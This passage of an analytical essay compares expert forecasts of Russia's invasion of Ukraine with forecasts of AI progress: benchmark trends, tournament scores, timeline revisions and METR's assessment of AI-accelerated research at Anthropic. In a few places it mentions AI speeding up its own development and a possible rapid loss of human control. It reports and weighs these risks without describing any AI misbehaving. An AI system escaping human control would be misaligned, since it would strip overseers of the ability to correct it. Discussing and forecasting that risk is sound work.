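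The two sides are partly talking about different people. Renz counts people as specialists only if they know the language and the region and have a record of research on the Russian military, usually from before 2014. Cohen and O'Brien also draw on news reports and magazines, and they don't name most of the analysts they quote, so readers often can't tell whether Renz would count them as specialists.

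Both sides quote Michael Kofman, one of the field's best-known specialists. Cohen and O'Brien quote his statement in January 2022 that Russia could do "almost anything" militarily in Ukraine. Renz quotes his warning that after the first move "it is difficult to predict how it might end", and his doubts that Russia could make lasting political gains. These statements are compatible, because Kofman was confident in Russia's military strength but doubtful about what Russia would achieve with it. Two days before the invasion, he and Jeffrey Edmonds wrote in Foreign Affairs that Ukraine's size made it "impractical" for its weaker army to mount an effective defence. Renz is probably right that careful specialists avoided saying how many days a Russian victory would take, but at least some of them expected Ukraine to lose the conventional war.

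Another defence is that Russia did not fight as analysts had expected. A senior officer told Cohen in 2023 that Putin and the FSB had spoiled a sound military plan. Some analysts say the original plan had three lines of attack instead of five and took Ukrainian resistance more seriously. Russia also spared much of Ukraine's communications and power supply, and Hanania noticed that it was not making full use of its advantage in the air. Analysts whose forecasts assumed massive opening strikes could fairly say that Russia never carried them out.

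Cohen and O'Brien reply that bad logistics and tank columns vulnerable to ambush by light infantry would have caused trouble under any plan. They add that analysts described attacking from many directions as a Russian strength before the invasion and called it a mistake only afterwards. They make a good case, though neither side can show how a better plan would have turned out. The defence is also weak for a forecaster because the agencies knew that Putin expected Kyiv to fall in three days, and an army that expects so little resistance is likely to prepare badly for it. Russia's overconfidence was therefore a reason both to expect an invasion and to doubt that it would go well.

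Some analysts, such as Mark Cancian, also say that Russia nearly won and might have succeeded if it had secured Hostomel airport in the first days. Cohen and O'Brien answer that a Russian column would still have had to enter a large, hostile city full of armed civilians, and that Ukraine could equally have had better luck. A near miss would make it more reasonable to have predicted a Russian victory, but not to have treated it as almost certain.

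In *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (The National Interest, 2024), Peter Rutland, a professor of government, reports that critics accuse Cohen and O'Brien of wanting to discredit opponents of full support for Ukraine. He also points out that Russia occupied 27% of the country at its peak and still held 18% in October 2024. These figures are a fair reminder that Russia's army was not useless, but Cohen and O'Brien were mainly criticising forecasts of a quick victory, and the later occupation does not make those forecasts correct.

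Rutland cites the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow's finding that countries that started wars since 1945 lost 80% of them. The figure depends on what counts as losing, and an attacker can capture a city and still lose the war. Even so, the finding was available to anyone in January 2022, and it was a reason to be cautious about predicting an easy Russian success.

Experts had also made similar mistakes before. Cohen and O'Brien recall that some professional analysts expected more than 10,000 American deaths in the 1991 war against Iraq, whose army they considered battle-hardened. Iraqi forces killed 96 Americans in action.

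### Whether the forecasts cost Ukraine weapons

CSIS argues that pessimism about Ukraine's chances limited the weapons it received before the invasion and slowed deliveries afterwards. Some analysts had opposed sending more. In January 2022 two RAND researchers wrote that any help Washington could provide in the coming weeks would be "largely irrelevant" to the outcome. An expert told a British parliamentary committee that Ukraine would lose a conventional war even with very capable weapons, and that Britain should consider equipping it to fight unconventionally.

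The RAND argument was partly that the weapons most likely to worry Russia, such as combat aircraft and air-defence missiles, could not arrive and become usable before an invasion. That could be true even if Ukraine had a good chance of holding out. But it was a weak reason to withhold weapons that might arrive a month or two into a longer war.

Renz says it is hard to verify in hindsight that a better forecast would have brought more weapons to Ukraine. Governments had other reasons to hesitate about sending them. According to the Fox News report cited by Myth Detector, lawmakers at Milley's briefings complained about slow military aid, and administration officials replied that large deliveries could give Russia an excuse to invade. The National Interest also mentions the fear that Russia would capture advanced weapons.

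The fear that Russia would capture equipment depended partly on how the war was expected to go, because an army that collapses loses more of its equipment than one that holds. The worry about giving Russia an excuse did not. The forecast alone did not determine policy. Britain sent Ukraine light anti-tank missiles before the invasion, which would have been useful to either a regular army or guerrillas.

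Still, the forecast should have made a large difference to anyone weighing the value of slower deliveries. Suppose a shipment would take a month to arrive and would help only if Ukraine's army was still fighting by then. An official who gave that a 50% chance should have valued the shipment five times as much as one who gave it a 10% chance. Governments that withhold weapons because they expect a quick defeat also make that defeat more likely.

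## How forecasts of AI progress have gone wrong

AI forecasters have also been wrong in both directions. Over the past few years most expected too little progress, though several famous predictions gave dates that were much too early. Many of the forecast deadlines have passed, so we can compare the forecasts with what happened.

### How to measure a jump

A discontinuous AI development is an advance that is much larger, or comes much earlier, than the previous trend implied. One way to measure its size is to count the years the previous trend would have taken to reach the same point. The research group AI Impacts used this method in a study of past technologies.

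The most widely used trend in AI progress comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then works out a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model's success rate drops to 50%. In August 2025, Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the horizon had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025.

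Suppose a new model's horizon is eight times the previous record. That is three doublings, or 630 days of progress at the historical rate. If the model appears 630 days after the previous record, it is on trend. If it appears after 30 days, it is 600 days early, which is a large discontinuity.

Greenblatt had seen fairly strong arguments for an eight-hour horizon by that August. Instead, he found that progress was about 50% faster than the historical rate, without "any very large jumps". Forecasters can fall far behind even without a jump. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every 210 days grows about 11-fold, while one that doubles every 135 days grows about 42-fold.

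The reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 shows how fast scores can rise. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all its environments and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. If we start from 1%, the odds of success on the standard setup rose from 1:99 to more than 2:1, doubling almost eight times in eight months.

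Few forecasters would call that rise slow, but we can't say how far it was from the trend, because a new test has no earlier scores. Two scores also don't show whether the rise was steady or sudden. People who build AI tests usually pick problems that current models fail, so a starting score near zero is partly a result of that choice.

### The 2022 tournament

The best scored record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and they were rewarded for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The organisers wanted to know whether people who disagreed could change one another's minds, and whether those who did well on short-term questions held different views about the long term. The institute's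 *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had answers by mid-2025.

Four of the answers concerned how well AI would do on tests. Three of these tests were MATH, which contains competition problems, MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY, which asks about long passages of text. The fourth answer concerned whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI achieved, as listed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

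| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did worse on all four results. The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results depended on the same improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and the combined ratio in the experts' favour may not be much higher than the 4 to 1 for the Olympiad alone. If the results were independent, multiplying the ratios would give about 65 to 1.

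The same people overestimated progress in green technology, so they did not simply assume that technology would stand still. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

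Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. As individuals, neither group beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts peace looks accurate for the same reason. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than their individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

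Participants' accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought AI or anything else would be by 2100. The experts' better results on AI therefore don't support trusting their views of the far future more.

### Forecasters who used the old rate

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The panel defined AGI as a system that beats the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. If the panel does come to agree that AGI exists,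 the median expert expects this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Combining the experts' two medians gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

The panel also forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected the best model to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

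The panel's forecasts look like a sensible extension of the older, slower trend. A horizon of 1.5 hours that doubles every 210 days reaches about 3.5 hours by 31 December, almost exactly what the panel forecast. If it doubles every 135 days, it reaches 5.6 hours. The match may be a coincidence, because Greenblatt's doubling times are for the 50% horizon.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, describes making this mistake himself in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), where he scores his own forecasts along with other people's. He joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

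Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too low. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate about halfway between the old one and the new one, which was a reasonable hedge but turned out to be too low. He also underestimated gains from low scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

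Forecasts about mathematical research were much further off. In a survey reported in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, AI researchers predicted that AI would prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals in 2066. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. He had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. He had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, but the gap was small.

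A group that expected fast progress was better at forecasting AI test results. At the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, answered a survey about what would happen that year. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table gives some of their median forecasts, from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
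|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Some forecasts were too high and others too low. On Cybench, some forecasters failed to extend the existing trend, and others thought companies would hesitate to publish alarming scores. For revenue, the survey supplied an out-of-date starting figure, but even forecasters who started from the right one and assumed revenue would triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold. Epoch AI also found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later, so one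 good year of forecasts is weak evidence of who is right about when such machines will arrive.

### Predictions that came too early

In *Mantic Monday 3/21/22*, Scott Alexander quoted a review of the AI questions that Metaculus had resolved by then. The reviewer found "weak evidence" that users had expected more AI progress than occurred, and called it inconclusive. Alexander gave one counterexample. In late 2020, Metaculus users expected AI to be able to write programs by about January 2027, but OpenAI released Codex, which could do this, in mid-2021. He didn't want to make too much of one case, which seems right, since a review of many questions is better evidence than a single memorable one.

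The review also dates from just before the progress that caught out the tournament's participants. Metaculus users may have been a little too optimistic before 2022 and far too pessimistic afterwards. Their estimate for when the first general AI would arrive fell from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023, according to If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*

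Famous people have made worse errors. In September 2026 the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five well-known predictions whose deadlines had passed, and marked four as missed:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
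- Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The one prediction that came true was an Olympiad gold medal, which superforecasters had thought very unlikely. But the ledger lists the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be extreme, so its four misses out of five don't show how accurate forecasts are in general. Todd found that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast about code fits that pattern better than Hinton's forecast about radiologists.

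*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, also predicted faster progress than occurred, though it was closer than most forecasts. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to 75%.

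### The revisions of 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had already pushed back their dates during 2025. According to FutureSearch, which had worked on the original forecast, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that codes better than the best engineers slipped to 2029, and Lifland's to about 2032. Kokotajlo cited better models of AI timelines and slightly slower progress than expected. The critic Gary Marcus announced the delay in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*.

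The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported almost no change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said they felt "somewhat more confident".

Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made their largest revision, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was now making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have been surprising, and had guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

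All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, meaning a system that a company would rather have alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. They considered whether their model had the wrong settings or the wrong structure, but could not reach a strong conclusion about what had gone wrong.

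Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, with AI speeding up research in a potentially runaway loop.

When a measurement contradicts a model so strongly, either could be wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster gave a large speed-up a 4% chance and thinks METR would be ten times as likely to publish such an estimate if the speed-up were real. Her probability should rise to about 29%. Lifland and colleagues moved further, but they had other evidence. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research work it has automated gave a date of late 2027, and extending its staff's reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Neither method uses METR's estimate, although both rely on the same company.

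Karthik Tadepalli, who initially endorsed METR's findings, thinks people are now changing their minds too quickly. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that METR's report is evidence only about automating AI research. Many people with later forecasts accept that this could happen soon but expect slow progress afterwards, because AI would still have to gather data in other fields, which the report doesn't address. Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic's researchers had more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. His first objection applies to the forecast of AI that beats experts at everything, but not to the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher.

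*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's time-horizon trend with internal OpenAI and Google figures for the length of tasks AI completes in real research work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or almost three years of progress at the historical rate. Naam also found that the gap was growing. If that continues, even a correct forecast of test scores will make AI seem more useful in research than it is.

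### Multiplying many steps

Some low forecasts come from the way a forecaster combines probabilities. In Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, the two researchers argued for a figure far below the 10% to 45% that the judges of an essay contest had given. They had a demanding event in mind. AI would have to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. They listed ten things that must all happen, and estimated the chance of each one given that the earlier ones had happened:

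| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| A massive increase in chips and power | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% |

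These ten probabilities multiply to 0.4%. The multiplication is valid, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds". But the result is very sensitive to the individual estimates, which have a geometric average of about 58%. If the average were 79%, the result would be about 10%, or 25 times higher. Few people can tell from intuition whether an unfamiliar step has a 58% or a 79% chance, and someone who is slightly too cautious about each step will be extremely wrong about the product of all ten.

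A second problem is that the steps are related. For example, AI development might have a 30% chance of being easy and a 70% chance of being hard. If it is easy, each of five steps has a 95% chance of success, and if it is hard, each has a 30% chance. A forecaster who considers each step separately will give it a 49.5% chance, and multiplying those five chances gives about 3%. The true chance that all five succeed is about 23%, nearly all of it from the easy case. The forecaster wrongly keeps using 49.5% after the first few steps have succeeded, when those successes are a sign that development is easy.

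Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this danger and say they avoided it. For instance, they assumed that a world close to transformative AGI would build chip factories much faster, and they raised their estimates of the risks of war and regulation in such a world. But it is very hard to imagine nine successes vividly enough to estimate the probability of the tenth. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were also pessimistic that AI would rapidly improve the hardware it runs on. If AI that has completed the early steps can do much of the work on the later ones, the probabilities for the later steps should be higher, perhaps by a lot.

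A list of necessary steps can also leave out other routes. If there are two independent ways to complete a step and each has a 40% chance of working, the step has a 64% chance of being completed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to keep their steps general for this reason. Their forecast has 17 years left. AI's recent success at mathematics and coding makes their 60% estimate for the algorithms look low, but it doesn't refute the forecast, because much of their case concerns robots, cheap computing and factories.

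### Which errors resemble status-quo bias

A forecaster who expects AI to continue as before might mean that its abilities will stay where they are, which is ordinary status-quo bias, or that they will keep improving at the old rate. The second forecast allows for enormous change but can still be far too low.

The researchers who expected AI to prove publishable theorems only in 2066 come closest to the first kind of error. Many of them probably could not picture the result, much as analysts could not picture a large land war in Europe. The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for Olympiad gold also looks like status-quo bias, but they were too optimistic about hydrogen, which suggests that they were too cautious about AI in particular. The panel's time-horizon forecasts, Todd's early ones and the revenue forecasts are closer to the second kind, because the forecasters followed a trend that then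 sped up.

Metaculus users moved their date for general AI earlier twice in a row, but this is only weak evidence of attachment to the status quo, because an unbiased forecaster would do the same about a quarter of the time. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, which attachment to the status quo doesn't explain. Its model already assumed that AI would speed up research, and its 4% is better described as overconfidence in that model.

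Forecasters with no attachment to the present can still reach the same low number as those with status-quo bias if they multiply too many cautious estimates. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that they expected "stunning advancements in AI" and that their answer had surprised them.

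## What the Ukraine case can and cannot teach AI forecasters

*Predicting a global catastrophe*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, was an early attempt to draw general lessons from the invasion. It used the invasion as a model of how governments, pundits, prediction markets and ordinary people would respond to an approaching global catastrophe, such as an asteroid impact or a nuclear war. One lesson was to believe officials who say a catastrophe is imminent. Another was that officials who deny an evident danger are probably lying to prevent panic.

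Both lessons are too strong. A reader replied that anyone generalising from official warnings should also count the false ones about Iraqi weapons. Oleksiy Arestovych, an adviser to Zelenskyy, claimed that Ukraine's leaders had known the date of the invasion and kept it from the public, which fits the lesson about lying. But the defence minister set his alarm the night before the invasion for a flight to Donbas, so at least one of them can't have known.

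AI forecasters can take narrower lessons from the case, though each of them also has limits.

### "It would make no sense"

Robert de Neufville doubted in January 2022 that Russia would invade because, as he told 80,000 Hours, he didn't think invading made sense. People similarly argue that AI companies would not build their products if they believed those products could cause a catastrophe, so either the companies don't believe it or they will stop in time.

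An open letter that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprinted on his website suggests why a company might carry on. The signatories, who include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, see a real risk that AI will advance faster than people can understand or control it. They also say that every company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

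Suppose a company puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% if it continues, 9% if it stops alone while its rivals go on, and 2% if everyone stops (these numbers are invented). Stopping alone would ruin its business and make the world only slightly safer, so the company can sincerely call its work dangerous, continue with it, and ask for a joint slowdown. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

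Incentives are still evidence, and they may be better evidence about a company than about Putin, because investors, employees and governments can restrain a company, while hardly anyone could restrain him. But "no company would slow down alone" is also only a claim about what makes sense for a company, so forecasters should be just as careful with it.

To turn either claim into a probability, a forecaster has to estimate what the company's leaders believe. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that they expect their rivals to carry on regardless. She gives the company a 90% chance of continuing if they expect that and a 50% chance if they don't. She should then forecast a 74% chance that it will continue.

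### Announced plans

Putin denied planning an invasion, but AI companies announce their aims. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, calls artificial general intelligence the lab's long-term goal, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic said in November it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

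One objection is that AI companies exaggerate, since seeming close to a breakthrough attracts investors and staff. Some of their predictions have come true late or not at all. Amodei's forecast about code, for instance, gave too early a date, but he was describing a real change, since AI now writes more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code.

Anthropic made its statement in an S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before it first sells shares to the public. Investors can sue over misleading claims in an S-1, so the statement is better evidence than a remark in an interview. But they can also sue over risks the company left out, so its lawyers have a reason to mention even fairly unlikely ones.

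A company's published plan is also more like the tanks on the border, which could have meant an invasion or a bluff, than the secret plan to seize Hostomel airport. Spending on AI is similarly ambiguous. Google's parent company, Alphabet, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, but it could use much of that simply to serve more customers.

The AI equivalent of moving blood supplies would be a use of resources that makes sense only if AI can do research. For example, a company might take scarce computing power from its human researchers and give it to AI agents to run their own experiments.

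Even a sincere plan is weaker evidence in AI than it was in Ukraine. Russia clearly had an army that could cross the border, so evidence of a plan helped answer what analysts were unsure about, which was whether Putin would give the order. AI companies have already decided to try to automate research, and knowing this leaves forecasters with the harder question of whether they can.

### What insiders know

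AI companies have unreleased models and internal data, much as the American and British agencies had secret intelligence. In both cases, outsiders have had to decide how far to trust conclusions they couldn't check. *One year on*, the security consultancy Risk Intelligence's review of its own work on the war, describes a "cry wolf" reaction among allies who remembered the flawed intelligence of earlier years.

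METR, an outside organisation, has examined some of the secret evidence about AI. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

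METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains the main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. METR could still tell readers that evidence was missing and which findings depended on it. Paris and Berlin might have benefited from an inspector with similar access to American intelligence.

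Full access to the hidden evidence would not have ended the argument. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together.

Outsiders also have grounds for distrust. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public statement was more reassuring than the private one, so outsiders who assume that companies only exaggerate could underestimate AI's effects.

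Insiders can also be sincerely mistaken about themselves. Anthropic had supported an earlier report on these risks with a survey of how its staff used AI. METR (2026) judged in May that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing, and partly because people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

Well-placed people can also give conflicting accounts, as they did at Google DeepMind. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although some parts of the work were becoming automated while humans remained involved. In an interview published on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities.

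These accounts may be compatible, because "end-to-end" refers to the whole process of making a new model, and AI can speed up one part of it enormously without speeding up the whole very much. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, makes a similar point about Anthropic's code. If the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only so far. For example, if coding took half of a researcher's time and the other half couldn't go any faster, even instant coding would only double her output.

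Google's figures are consistent with a bottleneck. The News International reports that the share of code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from roughly 44% in April to 91% in September. People still had to repeatedly guide or contribute to about 88% of changes.

AI can also be a major cause of progress without making progress faster than before. If research problems have become twice as hard and AI has doubled what researchers can do, progress continues at its old speed, but without AI it would be half as fast.

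The two accounts also differed in purpose and date. Google wrote the October report to assess risks, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining the lab's recent success after it released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. The October finding deserves more weight in a forecast of how fast AI will improve, because it is about speed and Kavukcuoglu apparently gave no rate. But a forecaster who had read only one of the accounts would have been far too sure of what insiders believed.

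### Signs agreed in advance

Forecasters can interpret almost any news as support for what they already think. They can guard against this by writing down beforehand which signs would change their minds. Dmitri Alperovitch, for example, had been watching for Russian forces in Belarus. But the method works only if the sign is a good one, and the Institute for the Study of War chose a poor one when it waited for Putin to prepare the Russian public for war.

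Anthropic has published a sign of this kind for AI. Cotra describes a two-part test in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities:

- Anthropic observes, or expects, overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

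People already disagree about whether Anthropic has met the test, even though it looks precise. Anthropic said in early November that it might do so soon. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the catastrophic risks from the company's models in mid-July were low, but that those models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold.

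The measurements are consistent with all of these views. METR compared Anthropic's scores on a broad index of AI benchmarks before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's main estimate is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do. The index also covers well-specified tasks, while Anthropic's test is about overall capabilities.

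A disputed threshold is still better than none, because Cotra and a sceptic can now argue over whether the right figure is 1.4 or 1.9, and more data may settle the question. They could settle it sooner if Anthropic named the index, the baseline period and the people who would decide. Naming the people matters because a company that judges its own test has an interest in the result.

Forecasters can also choose in advance which signs would change their forecasts, and use simple arithmetic to check that the planned changes are consistent. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, and thinks METR's next estimate is equally likely to be high or low. If she would move to 60% after a high estimate, she should move to 20% after a low one, because the two must average to her current 40%. If she would drop only to 35%, the average is 47.5%,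 and that should be her forecast today.

### Whether it happens and how it unfolds

Hanania gave an invasion a probability 12 to 18 percentage points higher than Metaculus did on all four February dates he listed, but this was no reason to give extra weight to his views on how the war would go.

AI forecasters face the same problem with automated research. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) takes a similar view in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and thinks such a fast change would probably go very badly. Karthik Tadepalli, by contrast, expects slower progress outside AI research.

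Forecasts that start from the same measurement can differ widely. Suppose, for illustration, that AI now improves at twice its old rate, so that two years' worth of old progress takes one year. If the rate stays there, eight years' worth will take four years. If the rate doubles again after every two years' worth, the same progress will take less than two years, because the four stages will take a year, six months, three months and six weeks. We can't tell from METR's estimate of the present rate which of these will happen.

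Experts disagree even about what kind of change they are seeing. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports on a workshop about automated AI research. Some observers take the growing use of AI in the leading companies as a sign that full automation is coming, perhaps followed by a rapid loss of human control. Others see it as an ordinary extension of earlier software tools.

AI that can do all of a company's research is more likely to transform other fields than AI that can only write code. But a forecaster who has been right about what AI can do should still give a separate probability that it will transform other fields, and expect to need different evidence for that forecast.

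### When to prepare

Metaculus said during the war that it wanted its forecasts to help people "take action to avert unnecessary suffering". People can use the cost-loss rule, which is common in weather forecasting, to decide whether to act on a forecast.

Let C be the cost of preparing, L the loss that preparing would prevent, and p the probability of the event. Preparing costs C whether or not the event happens, while not preparing leads to an average loss of p × L. Preparing is therefore worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, that is, when p is greater than C ÷ L.

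Suppose, for illustration, that stocking blood banks and digging trenches north of Kyiv would have cost $1 billion and prevented $20 billion of damage in an invasion. These preparations would have been worthwhile if the chance of invasion was above 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. A 40% forecast was therefore far more than enough to justify them, and even a sceptic's 10% forecast would have been enough.

Whether to alarm the public was a separate decision. Zelenskyy said an alarm would have cost $7 billion a month from October, or $35 billion over five months. If it had prevented $50 billion of damage, again an invented figure, it would have been justified only if the chance of invasion was at least 70%, so a 40% chance would have been too low. If it had caused the country to collapse, as he feared, it would have prevented nothing, and no probability would have justified it. He could have accepted the 40%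 forecast and had the trenches dug without alarming the public.

*Predicting a global catastrophe* reports that some Ukrainian politicians and billionaires had left with their families by January, and suggests that they may have had inside information. The rule may also explain these departures, because a rich family loses little by leaving and so has a very low threshold. One reader said that, as a billionaire, he would probably have left at 40%.

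For AI, suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that automated research will lead to severe damage within two years. These figures are also only illustrative:

| Measure | Cost | Loss prevented | Threshold | Worthwhile at 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and emergency plans | $2 billion | $100 billion | 2% | Yes |
| A one-year halt to frontier training | $600 billion | $2 trillion | 30% | No |

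The government should hire the inspectors without first agreeing whether the true probability is 5% or 50%, but whether it should halt training depends heavily on the forecast.

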